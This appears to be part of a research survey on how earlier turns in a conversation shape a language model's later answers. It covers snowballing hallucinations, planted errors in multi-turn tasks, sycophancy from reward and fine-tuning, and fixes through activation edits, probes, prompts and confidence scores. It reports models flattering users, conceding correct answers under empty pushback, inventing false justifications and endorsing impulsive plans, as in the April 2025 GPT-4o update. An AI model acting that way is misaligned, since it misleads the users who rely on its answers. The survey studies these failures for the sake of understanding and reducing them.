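An earlier answer can also affect the rest of the same reply. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that take several steps to answer: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Only the senator questions depend on remembered facts.

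More than 95% of the replies opened with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning. If that word was wrong, the model went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as wrong when given them in a separate conversation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

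These rates may be somewhat too high. The right answer to the checking questions was "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would seem good at spotting its mistakes. The example with 9677 still shows how a wrong first word can lead to a false claim that the model would probably not make otherwise.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95% of its replies contained a false claim that it could identify as false when asked separately. Reasoning first prevents a hasty "yes" or "no", but a mistake early in the reasoning can also lead to further false claims.

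Evidence from long factual answers suggests that larger models are more affected by their own errors, in relative terms. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes. A false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion parameters.

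The larger model still makes fewer errors, whether the previous claim was true or false. After a true claim, the next one was false 74% of the time for the small model and 29% for the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives roughly 80% and 50% after a false claim, so the larger model's error rate rises more after a false claim.

A difficult topic may also lead to two false claims in a row, even if the first didn't influence the second. Chakrabarti partly addresses this with an experiment in which a stronger model adjusted the word probabilities between one false claim and the next. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But the stronger model also contributes its own knowledge, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from undoing the first error's influence.

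### Planting errors in a long calculation

One way to isolate the influence of earlier errors is to plant them and keep the task the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a running sum. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up that word's number and adds it to the total.

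If a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p* to the power *t*. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if its accuracy were 95.5% or lower, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy evidently fell over the course of a run.

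A model's accuracy may fall during a conversation because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with different shares of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the next turn wrong.

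When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so greater size largely solved the problem of length. But even the largest models became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors, at least in one family of models. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation, or that the software's removal of old reasoning from the history may help. They found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

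The task is artificial, and the prompt contains all the information needed for the right answer, so a model can ignore a bad total by working through the numbers again. It isn't clear that reasoning would protect factual answers equally well, because a model that has misremembered a fact may misremember it again.

### One task over several messages

Users often give their requirements bit by bit, and a model may answer before it has all of them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this hurts performance. They split each of 600 complete tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

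In one task, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to end up with 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user might mention the melting only at the end. A model that answers before then would answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and he gains only 12.

As a control, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. The 15 models' scores with the list were 95% of their scores on the original task, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average. They fell nearly as much for stronger models as for weaker ones, with a drop of about 38% for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1. The tasks involved writing code and database queries, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising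 documents, rather than answering simple factual questions.

Most of the drop in scores came from inconsistency. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Across ten runs of each conversation, the score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

Premature answers seem to be part of the reason. In the code and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when their first attempt at an answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Later attempts were also longer than answers to a single complete request, which suggests that the models kept building on earlier guesses. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than those written from a complete request.

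However, the comparison between early and late answers probably overstates the harm. The problems models answer early may differ from those on which they wait. The conversation also ended as soon as an answer was correct, so if the researchers measured progress against the messages actually exchanged, a successful first attempt would always count as late.

In a better test, the user repeats all the requirements in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 across four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the list with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 with the earlier conversation and 84.4 without it. The final request was essentially the same, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the scores. But that conversation contained both the user's incomplete requests and the model's replies, and this test doesn't separate their effects.

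Reasoning helped the Qwen3 models in the running sum, but here the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. The difference may come from what stays in the history. The running sum leaves only one number per turn, whereas in the tasks of Laban and colleagues, reasoning models wrote replies that were 33% longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that could later be confused with the user's requirements.

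### How much of the loss comes from the model's replies?

Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The models' scores fell by 13.7 to 22.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when they received the task in pieces. The researchers then replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

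Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the score by only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss. Shorter histories don't explain the gain, because repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply worked equally well in a smaller sample. The effect varied widely by task and by model. Scores rose 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software tools but fell 13.3 points on code, where earlier replies presumably contained useful work. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell 14.9 points across all tasks.

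In tasks with a clear right or wrong result, the edit turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance. When the researchers ran 60 of their strongest single-reply edits three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Replaying the user's messages may also understate the gain, because the simulated user wrote them in response to the original replies. If the edit removes a question the model asked, the user's answer to it makes little sense.

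Still, the small average gain from replacing the model's replies suggests that they are not the main cause of the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret their incomplete requests. This would fit the results, because those requests remain in the conversation when the model's replies are replaced.

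## Why do earlier turns have this influence, and can it be removed inside the network?

The influence comes partly from a model's initial training on text and partly from the later training that makes it a chat assistant. Rewards for agreeing with users probably make models more sycophantic, but they can't be the whole explanation, because some models give up correct answers before any training on rewards. Editing a network's internal state can remove most of the effect of an earlier yes/no answer, usually with few side effects, but that isn't quite the same as restoring the answer the model would give in a new conversation.

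### Rewards for agreeing

Chat models learn partly from people's choices between pairs of replies, and people may prefer replies that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants of the time and then investigated this possible cause in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. One of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged a correct answer.

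The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset of human choices. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted people's choices from these features. It got 71.3% of new choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

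Six points sounds small, but training can amplify it. In a reward model's scores, a 56% preference for agreement is worth ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 points. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises the score *r* minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The best possible result gives each reply *y* a probability of

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

With β = 0.1, an extra 0.24 points multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^2.4, or about 11. A model that agreed with a wrong claim 10% of the time would then agree 55% of the time. However, the truthful reply also gets extra points for being truthful. If the two bonuses are equal, they cancel out, so the preference for agreement alone doesn't determine the effect of training.

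When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several replies, picking from more replies made the chosen one less likely to adopt the user's mistakes. But they also found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

The same reward model also scored replies to 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing replies, because they were the best of 4,096 attempts while the corrections were short and gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

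A more recent analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people's preference for agreement is weak and often justified. It examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others, measuring how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

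In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, the corresponding figures were 14.2 and 23.4 points, so the preference for agreement was stronger for the invalid claims. A model can thus learn something from one platform's users that it would not learn from another's annotators.

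Developers also use language models to judge replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write the criteria. For social harmony, the criteria rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with the criteria and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. It failed 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral judge. A two-point increase is small for criteria chosen to favour agreement, but the gap between these models and those trained on opposite criteria almost doubled over the second half of training, so a longer run might have done more harm.

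The best-known failure in a deployed product came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o led ChatGPT to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

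The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test specifically for sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes and OpenAI has not reported their separate effects, the episode is only suggestive evidence about rewards. It also concerned flattery and emotional validation more than factual answers.

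### What each stage of training adds

If rewards were the main cause, sycophancy should appear when training on preferences begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These included base models, which have had only the first training on text, models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, and the released chat models.

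In one test, the researchers put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. They measured the model's lead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its own answer to that of the suggested one. The push is how much the sentence reduces this lead. A model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

The imagined model that gives Astana 90% and Almaty 10% has a lead of ln 9 = 2.20. A push of 1.5 leaves a lead of 0.70, so Astana is still ahead with 67%, but a push of 2.5 makes the model answer Almaty. Another model that gives Astana 99% has a lead of 4.60 and keeps its answer under the same push of 2.5. That model changes its answer less often, but it gives the user's claim the same weight.

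This is largely what happened in training after the base stage, which multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20 but raised accuracy by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The push didn't shrink to match, and in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models the difference between the strongest and weakest suggestions grew several-fold. The chat models therefore flip less often in this test because their answers are firmer, which protects wrong answers from correction as much as it protects right ones.

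Base models also responded more to some speakers than to others, for example more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of Yao and colleagues' 200 comparisons between two kinds of suggestion, the base model and the released chat model ranked the two in the same order, so chat training can't have created this ordering. Some of the influence doesn't require trust in a speaker, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had 50–100% of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

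The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers sorted correct answers into five groups by the size of the model's lead. The three base models they could test gave up at most 20% of their answers in nearly every group. The released chat models gave up more than half of the answers with the smallest leads and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest.

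In the Tülu 3 models, this behaviour was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every training stage. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for pleasing anyone, but users in the example conversations may mostly object when something is wrong, which would teach the model that an apology and a new answer usually follow an objection. Yao and colleagues didn't test which part of the training data is responsible.

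An objection that named another answer was even more effective. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the chat-trained models adopted the wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came after their answer, they adopted it on 61% to 100%. The OLMo 2 chat models gave up all of their firmest answers, but Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception and gave up only about a quarter. So seeing their first answer did little to stop most of these models from changing it. It did help Gemma keep its answer in the city-latitude experiment, where the opposing advice came from another model instead of the user.

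The finding about base models is less secure than the one about chat models. Base models haven't learned to converse, so their behaviour depends on how researchers present the conversation. Yao and colleagues tested only two-turn conversations with one-letter answers, and they note that Genadi and colleagues found small base models abandoning about half their answers under a bare challenge.

Earlier turns can encourage agreement even when they contain no objection. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a 32,000-token conversation before a dubious claim. Conversations that revealed a user's personality and circumstances raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points, even when they came from a different invented user. An equally long series of mathematics, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so length alone doesn't explain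 the increase.

A one-paragraph profile of the user had a larger effect. Placed directly before the claim, it raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. When the long technical conversation came between the profile and the claim, the profile added 3.9 points. A program that stores facts about its users can therefore restore some of the influence that a new conversation would otherwise remove.

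### Does a model treat its own text as a reliable source?

Rewards for agreeing with users don't explain why a model sticks to its own answer when nobody has stated an opinion. The blog post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* proposes a reason that starts from how language models learn, but it doesn't include an experiment.

Other people wrote the text in a model's training data, so any sentence may contain facts the model doesn't have. In the post's example, a physics professor writes that a certain method is the state of the art in an obscure field. Readers who know nothing about the field can still infer that the professor will stick to this view and that it is probably true. Making the same inference helps a model predict the rest of the document, so training encourages it.

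This habit causes trouble when the model writes the text itself. If it invents the name of a method, it has learned nothing about the world, but it may continue as if it had read the name somewhere. The post argues that chat training makes this worse by teaching the model to write like an ideal expert. Experts rarely stop halfway through a text to say they were wrong, so the model becomes unlikely to correct itself.

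The argument fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that a visible answer lost its influence when the prompt attributed it to another model. But they didn't compare a base model with its chat-trained version, so we can't conclude from their result that chat training causes the effect. Yao and colleagues also found that chat training makes answers firmer even when no earlier answer is visible, which could partly explain why models tend to keep them.

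One reader of the post objected that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 does stop and backtrack when it lacks a fact. This agrees with the running-sum experiment, in which earlier errors didn't affect the Qwen3 models trained to reason. Such cases don't contradict the post, which predicts the problem only where later training gives no clear signal against it.

### Changing one earlier word

A better test of the argument is to put the same earlier answer into the conversation history of both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Armstrong did this for three base models, as part of the experiment on 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

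There are six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. For chess, the questions are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Any two questions about a subject form a pair, and either can come first, so there are 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in total.

For each pair, Armstrong inserted "Yes" as the model's answer to the first question and measured the log-odds of "Yes" for the second. Then the first answer became "No", with everything else unchanged. The effect of the first answer is the difference:

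shift = log-odds after "Yes" − log-odds after "No".

Suppose a model has an 80% probability of calling chess a game after saying that it is a sport, and a 50% probability after saying that it isn't. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so the shift is +1.39. A positive shift means the second answer moves towards the first, and a negative shift means it moves away.

In 21 of the 22 models, changing this one word moved the probability of the second answer by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The shift was positive for most pairs in all three base models, but negative for most pairs in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. The table shows the share of pairs with a positive shift before and after instruction tuning.

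| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 93% | 48% |

The negative shift conflicts with the simplest version of the blog argument, under which a model that treats its own text as more reliable after tuning should follow it more closely. But a negative shift can occur without distrust. A model that has called a tomato a fruit has some reason not to call it a vegetable as well. Most of the questions are also about judgements, while the argument is mainly about claims of fact.

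Logic alone can't explain the negative shifts either. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B, had a positive shift on 12% of pairs when the system prompt told it to answer as an adult in an opinion survey, and on 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The questions and inserted answers were the same. The five other models tested with both prompts changed by less than 18 points. An instruction to resist an earlier answer could therefore help in one setting and make matters worse in another.

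### Removing the trace of the earlier answer

A language model stores a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong recorded the list right after the inserted "Yes" and right after the inserted "No", and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction in that space, which represents what the answer changed inside the network.

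The directions for different questions were related. The more similar the directions for two questions, the more positive the shift between them tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model. Averaging the directions gave a single one for all topics. To remove it, Armstrong edited the network's internal state *h* as follows:

new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *m*)*u*.

Here *u* is the shared direction scaled to length 1, *h*·*u* is how far the state extends along it, and *m* is the average extent in ordinary text. If a state extends 5 units along *u* and the average is 1, the edit subtracts 4 units. Everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. After the edit, every state has the same value along *u*, so that value can no longer be used to tell whether the earlier answer was "Yes" or "No".

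The edit removed the shared direction from all tokens in the layers where later tokens pick up information about the answer. On subjects not used to find the direction, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model, including when Armstrong separated the questions by how confident the model was. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left between 75% and 106% of the effect. The shared direction is therefore clearly involved, and the result doesn't come from just disturbing the network.

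Instruction tuning seems to change how the rest of the network uses this direction. Moving the internal state a fixed distance along it pushed the second answer the opposite way for 0% to 21% of questions in the base models, 14% to 49% in the matched instruction-tuned versions, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. This would explain how the same direction can shift answers positively in one model and negatively in another.

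Which parts of the network carry the effect also depends on model size. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the whole effect came from the ten most influential attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of it. If someone found the responsible heads in a small model and disabled their counterparts in a large one, most of the effect would probably remain.

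### What the removal costs

The first version of the edit badly damaged one model, Gemma-2-27B. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times its normal value, and its accuracy on MMLU fell by 23 points. Most of the damage came from editing the first token, to which many models direct a large share of their attention whatever the token is. When Armstrong left that token unedited, Gemma's perplexity rose by only 10% and that of the 18 other instruction-tuned models by at most 1.3%. The edit still removed at least 86% of the effect.

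The edit changed some answers even when the conversation contained no earlier answer. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their answers to questions asked on their own, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B 66% and Qwen3-1.7B 60%. The direction seems to contain part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. This is a serious problem for history independence, because two conversations can then agree on an answer that differs from the one the unedited model gives when the question is asked alone.

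Even when a model's standalone answers survive, removing the shift doesn't guarantee history independence, though it is necessary for it. The experiment compares a history containing "Yes" with one containing "No", but compares neither with a new conversation. If a model says "Yes" 60% of the time when asked directly and 80% of the time after either earlier answer, the measured shift is zero even though the history changes the answer.

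A model may also respond differently to inserted answers than to its own. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed an inserted wrong answer far more often than its own answers. Armstrong acknowledges this limit and the restriction to yes/no questions. Armstrong also didn't test tasks in which a model needs to stay consistent with earlier turns, where removing the influence could do harm, and therefore advises against using the edit without testing it on the intended task.

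Even if the edit passed those tests, it would need access to the network's internals, so people who use a closed model through a chat window or API couldn't apply it. The developer would also have to run it on every reply, whereas activation consistency training changes the weights so that the internal states match those for the clean prompt.

### Correcting for persuasion and pressure

Persuasive text also acts through a limited set of components, at least in multiple-choice questions. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four open families a question and a passage arguing for a wrong option. They also ran each model with a neutral sentence in place of the passage. Then they copied the output of one component at a time from the neutral run into the persuaded run to see which copies restored the right answer.

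A few attention heads in the middle layers had most of the effect on the answer. These heads mainly copy whichever option they attend to. Heads in earlier layers respond to keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and alter the internal states of the options so that the copying heads attend to the wrong one. In Llama 3, restoring only the attention pattern of one copying head raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 points from restoring its whole output. So persuasion seems to change which option the model selects without erasing the fact from the network.

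Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to these heads. Accuracy on questions with a persuasive passage rose by 12.3 to 41.3 percentage points, and the models kept at least 95% of their correct decisions on questions without such a passage. But the passages always argued for a wrong answer, so a correction that makes the model ignore all arguments would also score well. To show that the model still responds to good evidence, the test would need passages that argue for the right answer when the model is initially wrong. The researchers leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes its answer freely.

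A single correction inside the network may not work for every kind of sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied two models in conversations where the assistant first corrects a false claim or declines to take sides on an opinion. The user then pushes back, and the model either keeps its original response or agrees with the user. They trained linear probes to tell the two outcomes apart. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state.

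A probe score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. A probe trained on factual cases in Gemma 3 12B scored 0.98 on other factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.91 and 0.61. Giving in about a fact and giving in about an opinion thus look similar inside Gemma but quite different inside Llama.

This difference matters for steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's internal state while it writes. Baez and colleagues could reduce how often Llama gave in, to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions with one combined direction, and to 9% and 7% with separate directions. Separating the directions helped only slightly on facts. All the factual conversations began with a correct reply from the assistant, so we can't tell from these results whether the steered model would still accept a valid correction.

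Some evidence suggests that a model could resist false claims without rejecting true ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise have distinct representations inside models. If they are also distinct in ordinary factual conversations, an edit could reduce sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement and praise largely intact. The model could then stop accepting false claims but still flatter its users.

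Researchers can also use a linear probe to change the training reward instead of editing the chat model while it runs. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward when it did. For instance, if an agreeing reply scores 2.0 and a truthful one 1.6, a penalty of 0.6 lowers the agreeing reply to 1.4, below the truthful one. Optimising for the new reward reduced sycophancy in several open models.

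This method addresses the problem that Sharma and colleagues found in reward models, and it could also reduce sycophancy that a model picked up during supervised fine-tuning. But if the probe flags every agreement with the user as sycophancy, training will also penalise the model for accepting a correct objection. If the penalty is strong, the model might also learn to write sycophantic replies that the probe misses.

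## Can prompts or an edited conversation history make answers independent?

Prompts and edited histories can make answers only partly independent. Instructions to resist the user make models firmer in some tests, but they do little for plain facts and can make a model disagree with the user for no reason. Leaving earlier text out of the input is more reliable, because a model can't be influenced by text it doesn't receive. But this also removes whatever was useful in that text, and a model that has learned a wrong fact will still repeat it in every new conversation. Unlike edits to a network's internal state, most of these methods work with closed models.

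### Telling the model to stand firm

The simplest intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a test of long arguments with a user, put such sentences before each follow-up. One was an instruction not to agree with statements "solely because they are presented by the user". Another was an instruction to be skeptical of information from the user and rely on the model's own knowledge. A model that took the second instruction literally would also discount the encyclopedia entry about Kazakhstan's capital, so the wording can determine which of the two errors a prompt encourages.

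*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) compared several prompts in five-turn conversations. In the debate test, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving any argument. In the factual test, the user asked a question containing a false assumption and kept insisting on that assumption. One prompt told the model not to be sycophantic. Another gave it the persona of "Andrew" and had it reason in the third person, an idea from psychological research on self-talk. The table shows the average number of turns the models held out.

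| Model | Debate: default | "Andrew" | Anti-sycophancy | False assumption: default | "Andrew" | Anti-sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 4.02 | 1.32 | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 4.56 | 1.76 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 4.40 | 3.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 3.04 | 3.31 |

The persona greatly helped the small models in debates, but the plain instruction made two of the four models give in sooner. In the tests with false assumptions, neither prompt had a consistent effect. The debate result is also easier to achieve than it looks. Holding the position was always right, so a prompt that made a model ignore the user completely would have scored five out of five.

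Telling a model not to be sycophantic can bias it against the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge between two parties, one of whom was the user. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the user by more than 11 points of log-odds whatever the instructions were. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user somewhat when told to ignore which party that was, or to answer as if it didn't know. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party by 5.9 points, so its answer still depended on who was asking.

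Careful prompt wording can reduce sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy and the opposite failure, withholding support that a user deserves. A strict prompt demanding factual replies cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64.4% to about 7%, but the model then withheld deserved support in 41.8% of cases. A more balanced prompt cut sycophancy only to 24.9% but caused almost none of those failures. The balanced prompt also cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2%. The researchers tuned this prompt by hand against the benchmark's scoring rules, so these results probably overstate how well it would work elsewhere. *FIGS* is also more about empathy than facts.

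Telling a model what kind of user to expect doesn't seem to help either. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) challenged GPT-4o's answers to factual multiple-choice questions. The model's average accuracy afterwards was 71.3% by default, 70.7% when the system prompt described an adversarial user, and about 64% when it described a friendly one.

### Asking the model to reconsider

If an instruction to be firm is too blunt, a developer could ask the model to check its answer before committing to it. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. A model reviewing its own draft has the same knowledge it had when writing it, so it has little basis for finding errors.

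Later tests of challenged answers had similar results. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers when pushed to reconsider. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushes led them to the right one in only 17 and 19 of 136 cases. The researchers note that the comparison is a little unfair, because a model can replace a right answer with any of several wrong ones but can correct a wrong answer only by finding the one right answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, and that neither challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

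Calculations are an exception. In Huang and Zhang's tests, when a user disputed Claude Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic, the model usually redid the calculation and got it right. A model has no comparable way to check the name of a capital city unless it can look it up.

### Changing who makes the claim

A program can also change the user's words before the model reads them, for example from "I think the answer is Almaty" to "Someone has suggested Almaty". *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested this kind of change by attributing a claim to a third person, such as a professor of computer science, instead of the user. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that first-person claims induce more sycophancy than third-person claims, and that the user's stated expertise makes no difference.

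Phrasing actual evidence in the first person has the opposite effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four open models a passage that supported the right answer after they had answered wrongly. They introduced the passage as a reference note or with "I think". Depending on the model, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when the passage was a note, and 40% to 56% when the same text was presented as the user's opinion. The difference was largest on fact-checking questions, where Llama 3.1 8B corrected 80% of its wrong answers with the note and 56% with the opinion.

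So these models seem to give a user's unsupported opinion too much weight and a user's evidence too little. Presenting both in the third person might reduce both errors. But a false document could also become more convincing if it were labelled as a reference note.

### Writing confidence scores into the history

A model that reads its earlier answer can't tell from the text whether it had been nearly certain or had guessed. Li, Miao and colleagues add this information with a method called Confidence-Aware Response Generation, or CARG. The model first answers in a fixed form, "The correct answer: X". The program then reads off the probability that the model gave to each of the five tokens and takes their geometric mean:

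confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅)^(1/5).

It stores this confidence score next to the answer, so at the next turn the model reads each earlier question with its answer and score. In principle, a model could then keep an answer scored 0.99 and reconsider one scored 0.80.

The researchers tested CARG with eight follow-ups, ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. To score a conversation, they devised position-weighted consistency, which counts early failures more heavily than late ones. Write *s*ᵢ = 1 if the answer is right at round *i* and 0 if it isn't. Then

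score = Σ *s*ᵢ γ^*i*, with γ between 0 and ½.

With γ = 0.4 and four rounds, counting the first answer as round 0, a model that is wrong once and then recovers (right, wrong, right, right) scores 1 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.224. A model that changes to a wrong answer at the second challenge and keeps it (right, right, wrong, wrong) scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, although it was right less often. Because γ is below ½, any single round outweighs all the later ones combined. This weighting makes sense if people tend to act on the first replies, but it is an odd choice for someone who keeps talking until the matter is settled.

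GPT-4o's accuracy over the eight rounds averaged 74.8% with CARG and 71.3% without it. About 78% of its first answers were right, so CARG prevented roughly half of the drop in accuracy. However, the researchers followed up only on answers that were right at first, so any text that makes a model stick to its answers would also have raised the score.

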